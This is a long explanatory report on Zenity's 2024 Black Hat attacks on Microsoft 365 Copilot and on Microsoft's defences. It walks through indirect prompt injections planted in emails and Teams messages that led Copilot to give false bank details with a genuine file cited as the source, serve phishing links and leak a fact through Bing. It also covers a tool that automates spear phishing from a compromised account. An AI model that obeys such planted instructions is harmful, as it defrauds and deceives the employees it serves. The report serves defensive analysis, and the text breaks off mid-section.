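# "Living off Microsoft Copilot": Zenity's 2024 Black Hat talk, Microsoft's response and the lessons for defending AI assistants

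## What the talk showed and what each attack required

Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for work. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, and bases its answers on the emails, chats, calendars and files that its user has permission to open. An employee can ask it to summarise the morning's email, find a figure in an old spreadsheet or draft a reply to a client.

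On 8 August 2024 Michael Bargury presented ways to attack Copilot in a talk, "Living off Microsoft Copilot", at Black Hat USA, an annual security conference in Las Vegas. Bargury is co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI assistants and so has something to gain from concern about them. He had earlier been a senior security architect at Microsoft, in the office of the chief technology officer for Azure security, according to *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024). Three colleagues from Zenity made the demonstrations: Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a software engineer in AI security, and Gal Malka and Lana Salameh, software engineering managers. The day before, Bargury had given a talk on Copilot Studio, the Microsoft tool companies use to build their own assistants, some of which leak data (*Links and materials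 for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, Zenity Labs, 2024).

An intruder who "lives off the land" uses tools already on the victim's systems and brings in as little as possible. Bargury's title applied the idea to Copilot, because whoever takes over an employee's account also gets an assistant that can search everything the employee can. Much of the talk covered such post-compromise attacks, in which the attacker already controls an account. Bargury kept a running score on the slides, which are available as Black Hat's *Living off Microsoft Copilot*. Halfway through, the team could profile an account's owner and read protected data, but it had failed to get in from outside or to get data out. It then added automated phishing to its successes. The last part of the talk addressed the two failures with attacks from outside, in which the attacker controls no account in the organisation and can only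 send or publish something that Copilot may read.

### How Copilot answers a question

A language model on its own has no access to a company's internal information. If an employee asks how many days of holiday the company allows, the model can only guess. Copilot addresses this with retrieval, which means searching for relevant material and adding the results to the text the model reads.

Sharbat described how Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to answer an employee's typed request in Zenity Labs' *A Look Inside Microsoft Copilot’s RAG System*. Copilot searches an index of the employee's material for items close in meaning to the request. It then combines the system prompt (Microsoft's standing instructions to the model), the request and the search results into a single text, which the model uses to write its answer.

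By default, Copilot searches email, Teams chats, the calendar, contacts, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, as Bargury wrote in Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024). It can also query Bing, but it gets only Bing's stored previews of the results and cannot visit the pages. Companies can add plugins that let Copilot take actions, such as sending an email or changing a customer record. The outside attacks that Zenity demonstrated needed only Copilot's ability to search and write an answer.

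Each retrieved item comes with a few lines describing it. For a file, these give the title, type and date of last change. For an email, they give the sender's name and address and the time of arrival, and Teams messages look much the same, according to Zenity Labs' *How Copilot Reads Your Emails and Teams Messages*. Sharbat worked out this layout by getting Copilot to print parts of the combined text, which took tens of attempts for files. Models can invent such output, so Sharbat tried to get the same details a second time before trusting them. The layout is therefore a fairly solid reconstruction rather than Microsoft's own specification.

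The last step concerns the references in Copilot's answers, which let the reader trace a statement to the document behind it. Zenity Labs' *Phantom References in Microsoft Copilot* explains that the model puts a source's number in its answer, and the application on the user's screen turns that number into a reference. The reference also carries over the document's sensitivity label, a tag such as "confidential" that other security products can act on. Sharbat and Malka found that they could make Copilot attach references it would otherwise have left out, but only to material the search had already returned. This still gives an attacker considerable room to mislead, because the model chooses which number goes beside which sentence, and the user sees a genuine document whether or not it supports the sentence.

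### How an outsider's message reaches the model

Anyone can send an employee an email. If the employee then asks Copilot to summarise recent email, Copilot retrieves the stranger's message too, even if the employee hasn't opened it. Bargury described the summary request as the first one suggested in Microsoft's templates.

A calendar invitation works in the same way, and so does a Teams message, since Teams lets people write to users in other organisations. Bargury found that Copilot read such messages even before the user had accepted them, and that it did not distinguish outside senders from colleagues. One slide from the talk shows a real "Kris Smith" next to an impostor of the same name, and Copilot treated messages from the two alike. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a later attack on Copilot, separate from Zenity's experiments, in which the attacker's email also came in through the normal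 retrieval process.

An attacker gains from getting into the combined text because the model has no reliable way to treat retrieved material purely as something to read. The request, Microsoft's standing instructions and the stranger's email are all ordinary language in a single text, and the model is useful because it acts on instructions in ordinary language. Markers show where a file or an email begins, but they are text too, and a stranger who has learned what they look like can imitate them. Sharbat compared this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types a fragment of code into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, but a language model takes everything in through one channel.

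Text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in an email, file or web page that the model reads for the user. All of Zenity's attacks from outside were indirect. Bargury called the outcome "remote Copilot execution", after remote code execution, the security term for running one's own program on someone else's machine.

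Academic researchers reached a similar conclusion in the same month. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) describes how malicious text in the material Copilot retrieves can corrupt its answers, and treats this as a problem with retrieval-based systems in general. The evidence for the basic weakness therefore does not come only from Zenity, which has a product to sell.

### The six demonstrations

Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists six demonstrations, each with a video and the name of the person who made it. Wired counted five, as did Lazzaro's *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (2024), which drew on Wired's report. The counts may differ only because two of the six are versions of the same phishing attack, one automated and one manual.

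| Demonstration | Access needed | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing (Salameh) | Control of an employee's account | A tailored message to each of the employee's frequent contacts | The attacker must already be inside, and recipients must still fall for the message |
| Hand-made phishing email (Salameh) | Control of an employee's account | One convincing reply to a colleague, drafted by Copilot | As above, and the attacker does the asking and sending |
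| Reading sensitive content despite data protections (Sharbat) | Control of an employee's account | Sensitive content without the usual trace | The attacker must already be inside |
| False bank details (Sharbat) | None; one message to the victim | An answer with the attacker's account number and a genuine file as its source | The attacker must foresee the question, and the employee must pay without checking |
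| Link to a phishing site (Malka) | None; one message to the victim | An answer that sends the user to the attacker's website | The attacker must foresee the question, and the user must click |
| Small data leak through Bing (Sharbat) | None; one message to the victim | The answer to a yes-or-no question about company earnings | The attacker must foresee the question, the user must click, and very little gets out |

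In the abstract for *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues (2024) announced a backdoor that an attacker could plant in other people's Copilot conversations through plugins. None of the demonstrations on Zenity's list matches that description.

### From a compromised account

Spear phishing means writing a deceptive message for one specific recipient. It works better than mass mailing but takes far more effort, because the attacker has to learn whom the victim trusts, what they last discussed and how they write to each other. Salameh's demonstrations used Copilot to do this research.

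Zenity Labs' *Phishing is Dead, Long Live Spear Phishing* gives the example of an attacker who controls the account of an employee named Kris and asks Copilot who Kris's closest contacts are. One of them is Jane. Copilot finds their latest exchange, which shows that Jane is waiting for Kris to send a file of company guidelines. The attacker has Copilot draft the reply Jane expects, attaches a malicious file under the right name, copies in other people and sends it. Because the message comes from Kris's real address and continues a real conversation, companies' usual advice to staff (look at the sender, distrust the unexpected) would not have helped Jane much.

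LOLCopilot automates this. Zenity released it at the conference as a free, open-source tool for security testers, part of a larger toolkit called powerpwn. It queries Copilot from a program instead of the chat window. One part profiles the account's owner by finding frequent contacts, documents and even emails about password resets. Another finds the last exchange with each contact and has Copilot write a message in the owner's style. According to the abstract, the tool works with default settings in any organisation that has Copilot.

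LOLCopilot requires an attacker to already control an employee's account, a condition that Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) rightly calls "an important caveat". An intruder with that access could read the mailbox and write to colleagues from it without the tool, but the tool reduces the work involved. Bargury told Wired that a hacker might spend days on one good email, and that the tool could produce hundreds in a few minutes.

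Some of the coverage confused LOLCopilot with the attacks from outside. Schwartz, for example, presents Bargury as using the tool to switch bank account numbers. Zenity lists the tool with the post-compromise demonstrations and the bank-details attack separately, as one that needs only a message from a stranger.

The remaining post-compromise demonstration showed that Copilot could be used to bypass the labels and data-loss controls that companies place on sensitive content. In Lazzaro's account, Copilot also revealed material that the user had no permission to view, but this goes further than Zenity's own description.

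### The bank-details case

In Zenity's example, an employee in accounts asks Copilot for the bank details of a supplier, TechCorp Solutions, to pay an invoice. The attacker has already sent the employee an email worded to match the question they expect the employee to ask. When Copilot searches for TechCorp's account details, it retrieves both this email and the genuine file from the employee's company, and both go into the combined text. The email contains a false account number and instructions telling the model to rely only on this passage and cite the genuine file as the source. The model follows these instructions, so the employee sees a fluent answer that gives the attacker's account number and cites a document from their own company.

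The false data and the injected instructions in the email serve separate purposes. Lazzaro describes a simpler version with no instructions, in which the email just presents the attacker's account as the supplier's and Copilot passes it on. Copilot would presumably cite that email as its source, and an attentive employee might notice the citation. Bargury also said in the talk that references make detection possible, at least for people who look at them. The injected instructions are meant to remove that clue. They also make the references misleading to someone who only glances at them, because a familiar file name is a reason to believe the answer.

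An employee could still catch the fraud by opening and reading the cited file, which would not contain the attacker's account number. The older practice of calling a supplier on a known telephone number before paying into a new account would also expose it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* reports that the bank-details attack was added to the catalogue as a case study. The techniques added with it include manipulating citations, for example so that the right document appears beside the wrong data.

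Malka's phishing demonstration uses the same method for a different purpose. In the version on the slides, the user asks how to reach an administration page for one of Microsoft's business products. Copilot answers with a link that has the expected name but leads to a site the attackers control. The user would probably be less suspicious of this link than of one in a stranger's email, because it answers their own question and comes from an assistant their employer provides.

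### What the outsider had to get right

Before sending anything, the attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask. Bargury called the attack "surgical" for this reason and presented a guessable request in the slides as the condition for everything else. Bargury also thought the guess very easy, because the attacker needs only the gist of the request and Microsoft's templates supply popular ones. That is hard to dispute for "summarise my email", but the bank-details attack requires more. The attacker has to know the name of a supplier, pick an employee who handles its payments, and have the email in place before that employee looks up the account. The attacker still needs no knowledge of the victim's systems, as Bargury said, but does need some knowledge of the victim's business. Fraudsters who send false invoices already gather that sort of knowledge, so this requirement reduces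 the number of potential victims without making the attack far-fetched.

The data leak was much more limited. Copilot could not open web pages, and one of the ten safeguards Bargury's team counted kept ordinary web links and images out of its answers, which blocked the obvious ways of sending data to an attacker. Sharbat's demonstration leaked a single fact: whether Microsoft's earnings in a certain quarter had exceeded 53 billion dollars. The injected instructions had Copilot find the answer in internal files and show the user a link that depended on it, so a click told the attacker yes or no. Willison pointed out in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* that the user still had to be tricked into clicking.

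A yes or no is one bit of information, and at that rate an attacker could not extract a contract or a mailbox. One bit can still be worth money, and knowing whether a company's earnings beat a certain figure before they are announced is about as valuable as a single bit can be. But the attacker has to know in advance which question to ask. Bargury's general statement that an outsider could make Copilot find, analyse and extract sensitive data is true of this demonstration only on a very small scale.

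Neither the slides nor Bargury's written account gives a success rate for any of the attacks, and a video shows only a successful run, so how often they would have worked is unknown. This matters more than it would for an ordinary software flaw because a language model can respond differently to the same text each time, as Sharbat saw when trying to make Copilot print its own layout. A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can write to thousands of employees, but probably not for one who needs a particular payment from a particular firm. Lazzaro described the demonstrations as proofs of concept, not as evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot in these ways.

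## Bargury's case: hidden instructions give an outsider control of the assistant

Bargury published the argument behind the demonstrations in a Zenity Labs article on 14 August 2024, six days after the talk. He argued that an outsider whose message reaches Copilot can take over the assistant and use it with the employee's authority.

The attacker needs a way to put text in front of the model, a way to make the model treat that text as instructions, and something harmful the assistant can do. Bargury called this combination "remote Copilot execution". With Copilot, an attacker can deliver the text in an ordinary email and use a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to set aside its standing instructions, to take control. The harm can be a false answer, a leak or an action taken through a plugin. Zenity demonstrated false answers and a very small leak from outside, so the claim about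 plugins rests on reasoning about what Copilot could do with them. An attack needs the delivery, the control and the harmful capability, so a defender who reliably removes any one of them stops it.

### How far the comparison with remote code execution holds

Ordinary remote code execution can happen on a web server, for example, which has to accept requests from anyone. If a programming mistake makes the server treat part of a request as code, a stranger can put a program in the request and the server will run it. The stranger can then do whatever the server could do, such as read its files or change its records. Security teams rank these flaws among the most serious they deal with.

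Bargury matched the two step by step. In both, data comes in from outside, the system treats it as instructions, and the system can take consequential actions. Copilot's design strengthens the comparison. A conventional program follows paths its developers wrote in advance, whereas Copilot chooses and combines functions, such as searching company files or the web, for each request. Bargury compared the result to a small program, written in English for one request and then thrown away. Someone who can add to the English can therefore change the program. For this reason, Bargury classed the weakness as a flaw in the application, which joins the model to private data and useful functions, and not in the language model alone.

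Speaking as the attacker, Bargury said in TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), "I can do whatever Copilot is able to do on your behalf." The attacker never logs in, and Copilot searches the employee's files just as it would for the employee.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Copilots don't run code, as Schwartz noted in reporting Bargury's argument, so the attacker can't install a program on the victim's machine and can only use the functions Copilot already has. The results are also less predictable than with code, and the attacker has to wait for a suitable question, while many attacks on servers don't require anyone else to act. Control may also be brief, because Copilot kept no memory of earlier conversations, according to the standing instructions that Zenity extracted from it and showed in the Black Hat slides. The email would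 stay in the mailbox, though, and a later question could lead Copilot to retrieve it again.

The name therefore describes who gains control well, but it is a poor guide to how much damage they can do. Bargury wrote the abbreviation as "~RCE", with a tilde, presumably to mark it as approximate. A team from Rubrik Zero Labs has since used the same comparison, presenting an attack on Copilot as "remote prompt execution" at Black Hat in 2026, according to Callahan's *Remote Prompt Execution Is a New Vulnerability Class* (2026).

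### Why Bargury expects the problem to last

The attacks work because the model reads everything through a single channel. One of Bargury's slides sums this up as "data==instructions", programmers' notation meaning that the two are the same. Bargury concluded that attacks would continue as long as AI applications lack a strong boundary between data and instructions.

The slides add that, like remote code execution, the problem is "not going away". Programmers can usually fix a particular code-execution flaw for good, but new ones keep appearing because programmers keep making mistakes. Blocking one prompt-injection message leaves the underlying weakness in place, so in this respect the comparison makes Copilot's problem sound easier to fix than it is.

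Bargury therefore argues against relying on filters. If Microsoft blocked the wording Zenity had used, finding a replacement would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most, by the article's estimate. The same instruction can be worded in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always be incomplete. An AI model used as a filter can recognise unfamiliar wording, but it can also make mistakes that an attacker can look for. The slides quote the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote in 2022 that AI security problems can't be solved with more AI.

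The evidence for this is uneven. Zenity found ten safeguards in Copilot and got past them all, so a capable team could do it in August 2024. The estimate of minutes or hours comes from the team's own experience, and no published trials support it. Bargury also claims that models become easier to break as they become more advanced, but he cites only the opinion of people who write jailbreaks. An incomplete filter can still be worth having, and we can infer little from one successful bypass about how many clumsier attacks the ten safeguards stop.

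Bargury thought filters should be part of the defence. The article criticises companies for scanning every incoming file for malicious software while doing nothing about "promptware", Bargury's word for content with hidden malicious instructions. It argues that a stranger's email containing such instructions should never reach Copilot. But it also holds that filters are not enough, and that companies will have to manage the problem without expecting to solve it.

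### Watching what the assistant does

Bargury bases his main advice on the history of antivirus software. Early products compared files with a list of known malicious ones, and attackers evaded them by altering the file. Later products, called endpoint detection and response, monitor how programs behave and intervene when the behaviour looks harmful. Bargury wants defenders to make the same change for Copilot by recording what the assistant searches for, opens and does, and judging that behaviour.

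In practice, this means checking whether the assistant's actions fit the user's request. In Zenity's data leak, the user wanted a summary of recent email and Copilot searched for company earnings. A monitor could detect that mismatch without a list of forbidden phrases. The bank-details attack would be much harder to catch this way, because Copilot's behaviour fitted the request and only the account number was false. To catch it, a monitor would have to compare the answer with the document Copilot cited, or detect that the number came from a stranger's email.

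The article recommends that people who build assistants keep links and images out of answers where possible, or else restrict where the application may load content from. It also recommends that they ask the user before any sensitive action, avoid building a person's login into a plugin that others will use, and make the assistant's activity visible to security teams. Bargury presents these as ways to limit harm that make the assistant somewhat less convenient.

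Bargury's main complaint about Microsoft was also the lack of visibility. The article calls Copilot "a black box" that customers could not monitor properly without buying another Microsoft product. It reports that, as of 11 August 2024, neither Purview, Microsoft's data-protection product, nor Prompt Shields, its injection detector, had stopped or detected the attack. Bargury told Schwartz that Purview and Defender, Microsoft's main security product, could detect unusual patterns of use but not a single well-targeted message.

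In 2024 TechTarget quoted Bargury's complaint that companies had tools to catch malware in email but none to catch hidden instructions. That complaint is now largely out of date. By July 2025 Microsoft (2025) had connected Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud, so that security teams could see its detections across a company. A year later Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365 would detect prompt injections in email and quarantine those it was most confident about before an assistant could process them, which is close to what Bargury had asked for. The feature entered public preview in July 2026, with general release scheduled for early October.

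The protection has gaps. It is on by default, but only for companies with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2, which comes with licences such as Microsoft 365 E5. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that Copilot can also read shared mailboxes, such as a team's common inbox, and that these may need their own licences. Microsoft's notice covers email but gives no detection rate and doesn't mention Teams messages, which Zenity had also identified as a route for attacks. Companies can separately set a rule that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers. This rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack and also covers messages that have already arrived, but employees lose Copilot's help with mail from clients and suppliers.

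Security teams can also see more of what Copilot has done. A query for searching Microsoft's security logs, published on KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* page, uses a marker that shows whether Microsoft's detector found an indirect injection in an item Copilot read. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, the logs identify the emails and files used in a conversation but omit the full text of requests and answers, which investigators have to get from other Microsoft tools. Investigators can therefore trace which stranger's email influenced an answer, if the detector caught it or someone has reason to look.

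Microsoft (2026) announced in June that Defender can block an injection aimed at a coding agent on a developer's computer before the harmful action runs. Blocking the action is closer to the response Bargury had in mind than adding a marker to a log, but this protection does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### The dispute over permissions

Least privilege is the principle that people and programs should have access only to what their work requires. Many companies preparing for Copilot in 2024 focused on it because they feared employees would use the assistant to find salaries or contracts in carelessly shared folders. Bargury warned in his slides that "least privilege won't save us". The article describes careless sharing as an old problem that ordinary company search had already exposed, and argues that worrying about it distracted from the new danger of outsiders directing the assistant.

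Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who then led a team of authorised attackers at the games company Electronic Arts, instead emphasised that many organisations let employees open far too many files. "Now imagine you put Copilot on top of that problem," Rehberger told Wired, as quoted in Adaptive Security's *The Rise of AI Copilots is a Massive Phishing Risk*. An assistant that searches everything can take seconds to find a file of passwords that people might never come across in a forgotten folder. At the same conference, Richard Harang of Nvidia similarly advised companies to map which parts of their systems they trust and to put access controls first, TechTarget reported.

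Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of harm. Copilot can leak only what it can read, so if the employee in Zenity's earnings demonstration had not had access to the figures, Copilot could not have leaked them. Tighter permissions would not have protected the employee looking up a supplier's bank details, because that employee needed access to the genuine file and the false number came from the attacker's email. Even correctly set permissions leave a good deal exposed, since an employee's own files may contain trade secrets, as security researchers at Aim Labs noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

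Bargury's slogan is also too broad because asking for consent before sensitive actions and keeping personal logins out of plugins are themselves forms of least privilege, applied to what the assistant may do instead of what it may read. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a later account of attacks on Copilot, Rehberger states that indirect injection has no deterministic fix, meaning none guaranteed to work, and agrees that the right response is to restrict the actions an AI agent can take.

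### The entry in MITRE ATLAS

On 14 March 2025, MITRE added Bargury's account of the bank-details attack to ATLAS, a reference that defenders use. Zenity Labs announced the addition six days later, along with eight techniques and four sub-techniques drawn from Zenity's work. The techniques include writing content so that an assistant's search will find it, planting that content where the assistant searches, and hiding instructions from human readers.

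A catalogue like this gives defenders common names for the steps of an attack and helps them look for a place to interrupt each one. In this case, the attack succeeds only if Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions, and the user believes the answer. A company that cannot prevent one of these steps may be able to prevent another. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also links techniques to countermeasures, but some are of little use here. One is to withhold documents that reveal which sources an assistant searches, but it is already widely known that Copilot reads email. Other entries are still missing. For example, D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, had nothing mapped to the planting of malicious content described in MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*.

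MITRE files the bank-details case in ATLAS as an exercise rather than an incident, so the entry does not mean that criminals have used the attack. The entry isn't an independent test of the attack either, since the case came from Zenity. Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. According to its *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A security team with limited time can use the grades to decide which techniques to deal with first.

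### Zenity's interest and Microsoft's stake

Zenity profits if companies accept this argument. Its product page *Microsoft 365 Copilot* advertises protection against direct and indirect injection and uses Bargury's term "promptware". The call for independent monitoring of Copilot is also a call for the kind of product Zenity sells, and the complaint that outside security companies had to work out Copilot's design for themselves is about an obstacle to Zenity's own business. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check the reasoning about data and instructions without trusting Zenity. But claims that rest on Zenity's word, such as how quickly a blocked jailbreak can be replaced, call for more caution.

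Microsoft had a financial stake in Zenity through its venture fund, M12. Zenity (2024) announced on 30 July 2024, nine days before the talk, that M12 had led an investment in the company. The announcement mentioned selling jointly with Microsoft, and an M12 partner mentioned having seen Zenity's work inside Microsoft. M12's *Founders Feature* (2025) confirms the investment and adds that M12 supported a further $38 million round in October 2024. Zenity therefore had reason both to make the danger sound serious and to stay on good terms with Microsoft.

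Bargury praised Microsoft's efforts, telling Schwartz "They are working really hard" and pointing to the ten safeguards. The article describes working with Microsoft on the findings as "very positive". Given the investment, this praise deserves some caution too, but the safeguards are specific enough to count in Microsoft's favour.

The weakness also extends beyond Microsoft. Lazzaro observed in Fortune that Copilot is especially exposed because it is closely connected to company data, but that Microsoft's competitors are building the same kind of assistant. MITRE lists similar exercises against other companies' products. In one, from November 2023, a researcher used a shared document to extract a user's conversation from Google's Bard. In another, dated 20 August 2024, less than two weeks after Bargury's talk, the security company PromptArmor showed that a message in a public channel could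 make Slack's AI assistant leak private data.

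## Microsoft's case: expect some attacks to get through and limit the damage

Microsoft's public response to the talk was brief. Lazzaro reported that Phillip Misner, the company's head of AI incident detection and response, told Wired that Microsoft appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him to address the vulnerabilities. In a statement that Thurrott quoted, Misner compared "post-compromise abuse of AI" to other techniques that intruders use once they are inside, and said that prevention and monitoring across a company's systems and accounts help stop it.

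The comparison fits LOLCopilot but not the attacks from outside, because in those there is no intruder in the account to detect. Bargury told TechTarget that Zenity was working with Microsoft on everything in the talk, including ways to keep LOLCopilot from criminals. He said Zenity had deliberately made the tool very slow so that it would be hard to use on a large scale.

Neither company appears to have said publicly which demonstrations Microsoft fixed, or when. According to Zenity Labs, the two were still working on mitigations when Bargury's article came out on 14 August. The talk may have influenced later changes to Copilot, but no published source links them. Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences credits one change to a report by Rehberger and doesn't mention Zenity.

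### Safeguards before and after the talk

Several of Microsoft's defences predate the talk. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024), published on 28 March 2024, introduced Prompt Shields, which detects injected instructions, and Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. Zarfati gives the example of a stranger's email that makes an assistant find a password-reset message and pass on the link inside it. He warns that indirect attacks "essentially grant attackers control over your Copilot", which is very close to what Bargury argued more than four months later. Microsoft offered both defences to developers building their own assistants on Azure, its cloud service, but the post doesn't state whether Microsoft 365 Copilot used them.

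The Black Hat slides are better evidence of the defences Copilot itself had in August 2024. Copilot limited web access to Bing, passed on sensitivity labels, deflected some suspicious questions and ended some conversations. According to the slides, however, many items have no sensitivity label, and Teams messages never do.

Copilot's block on links and images has a longer history. In early 2024 Rehberger reported to Microsoft that an email containing a prompt injection could make Copilot hide stolen data in a link, which would send the data to an attacker if the user clicked it. According to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, the attack had stopped working by 2 July 2024, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links some months before the write-up appeared in August. Rehberger asked how Microsoft had fixed the problem but got no answer.

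The block annoyed some users. In a Microsoft community forum thread titled *CoPilot "An external link was removed to protect your privacy"*, one person complained that Copilot removed links to their own emails, calendar and Teams chats. Another was still looking for a solution in January 2025.

Microsoft later relaxed the rule. Gandhi (2025), in *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps*, announced that Copilot Chat would no longer remove a link if it appeared in the material used for the answer. Microsoft would instead check the link's reputation when the user clicked it. That material can include a stranger's email, so a phishing link in the email could now reach the user, who would depend on the check to catch it. A link the model had built to carry stolen data wouldn't appear in any source, so Copilot would presumably still remove it. The change made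 answers more useful but gave up some protection against phishing.

### When Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability

Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an action the user didn't intend. Microsoft reasons that all text in a model's input is there to influence the output. For example, an email's wording can change the tone of a summary without any security impact.

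Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity classification for AI flaws a year before the talk. In the current version, an injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is "important" if the user has to click at least once. Microsoft also lists attacks that only influence what the model writes, but does not rate their severity.

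This helps Microsoft's engineers put leaks and unwanted actions first. It can also delay work on a weakness that looks harmless on its own. Rehberger first reported only that Copilot could write invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. Microsoft opened a case in February, after he combined the characters with an injected email and a link to show a complete theft of sales data.

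The bank-details attack fits the classification badly. Copilot leaks nothing and takes no privileged action, because the employee makes the payment. Read literally, the table would class the attack as one that only influences the output, although it could cause a much larger loss than a minor leak. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a rating for it. As Rehberger observed, AI companies rely on a notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect to deal with false output. That notice is unlikely to stop an employee who sees the right supplier's name and a genuine company file beside the account number.

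### Making an injection less likely to work

In its July 2025 account, Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but describes deterministic detection of indirect injection as an open research problem. Its measures for keeping the model from following injected text are therefore all probabilistic.

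The simplest defense is a system prompt in which the developer tells the model how to treat outside material. It takes little work beyond writing and testing the prompt for each application. But the model has to interpret the prompt along with the attacker's text, and it may follow the attacker's text instead.

Spotlighting changes the outside material itself so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. Microsoft describes three versions:

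- Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the untrusted text. Because the marker is random, an attacker can't easily imitate it in advance.
- Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between all the words, so that every part of a long email carries the sign.
- Encoding turns the text into a code that the model can read but that looks nothing like the user's request.

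In each version, the system prompt tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text. Zarfati reported that datamarking prevented considerably more attacks than delimiting. But datamarking also alters the text the model works with, which can affect how well the model does the user's task.

Hines and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested the method on several tasks and models and found that it significantly reduced the success rate of attacks. Those results are more than two years old and concern the models of that time. Google researchers later studied a version of the method in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Models read text in short pieces called tokens, and the researchers found that the inserted markers helped mainly by breaking up the words that trigger an attack. They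 expected the defence to work less well in some languages. If this explanation also holds for other models, Spotlighting does less to help a model tell who wrote what than its design suggests.

Prompt Shields looks for injections before the model answers. It is a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort text into categories, and Microsoft updates it as new techniques appear. This is difficult because many injections look like ordinary requests. An instruction to forward all important emails is harmless when the user types it but an attack when it arrives in a stranger's message, so the classifier has to detect whether an instruction is out of place. It will miss some attacks and sometimes block legitimate content, and the application still has to handle any warning. Microsoft researchers have also developed TaskTracker, which looks for signs of injection in the model's internal activity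 instead of in the text.

Using several imperfect defences makes sense, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. If three filters each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand will pass all three. But an attacker who can test and revise a message will look for wording that all three miss, as Zenity did with Copilot's ten safeguards, so the real figure could be much higher.

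Microsoft has tested defences against people who adapt in this way. In its public contest, LLMail-Inject, more than 800 participants tried to defeat protections against injection, and Microsoft released over 370,000 of their prompts. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which other researchers can use to test their own defences. The contest was a far more demanding test than checking a filter against a fixed list of old attacks. But Microsoft's account of it gives no success rate, so a company can't use it to estimate how often a determined attacker would get through to Copilot.

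### Limiting what a successful injection can do

Microsoft says its approach doesn't depend on blocking every injection. It compares this to how software companies handle memory errors, a common kind of programming mistake that attackers use to take over a computer. Developers try to remove the mistakes, but operating systems also have protections that make the remaining ones hard to exploit. Microsoft also tells developers, in *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, to assume that injection will happen and to design systems expecting some attacks to succeed.

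Permissions limit what Copilot can leak, and companies can also use Purview to stop it from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels. These controls are deterministic because ordinary software enforces them. But companies have to set permissions and label files correctly, and rules based on labels don't protect files that somebody forgot to label. Employees also lose Copilot's help with the files that the company excludes.

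Microsoft also blocks known routes for getting data out. Some assistants used to display images from any web address, so an injection could put stolen data in the address and have the user's browser send it to the attacker. After Rehberger reported such a flaw, Microsoft blocked the route deterministically, and it took similar steps against some untrusted links. The guarantee covers only the route Microsoft has closed. Zenity's small leak through Bing, for example, got around Copilot's block on ordinary links and images.

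Where neither detection nor a fixed rule is enough, Microsoft asks for the user's approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to review and send it. This requirement is deterministic if the software gives the model no way to send the message alone, but it still relies on the user's judgement, and a busy person may approve a bad message. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* warns that asking people to approve consequential actions "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance". The developer guidance nevertheless calls approval the last line of defence.

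Approval also works only for actions that pass through the assistant, so it does nothing about a payment that the employee makes elsewhere.

The guidance acknowledges that combining all these measures has drawbacks. More layers make a system more complex and can slow it down, false alarms interrupt legitimate work, and each application needs its own combination.

### How information-flow control would stop an action

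Microsoft's most ambitious deterministic defence is information-flow control, an older computer security idea that researchers have adapted to AI agents (assistants that can take actions). The system labels data and tracks those labels as the data moves. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, an integrity label usually marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret.

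*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One email comes from an attacker and contains instructions to send a private message to an outside address.

The system labels the user's request "trusted" and the attacker's email "untrusted". It labels the email by its source, so it doesn't have to recognise the injected instructions. When the model reads both, the combination takes the more restrictive label, "untrusted", and so does anything the model then proposes.

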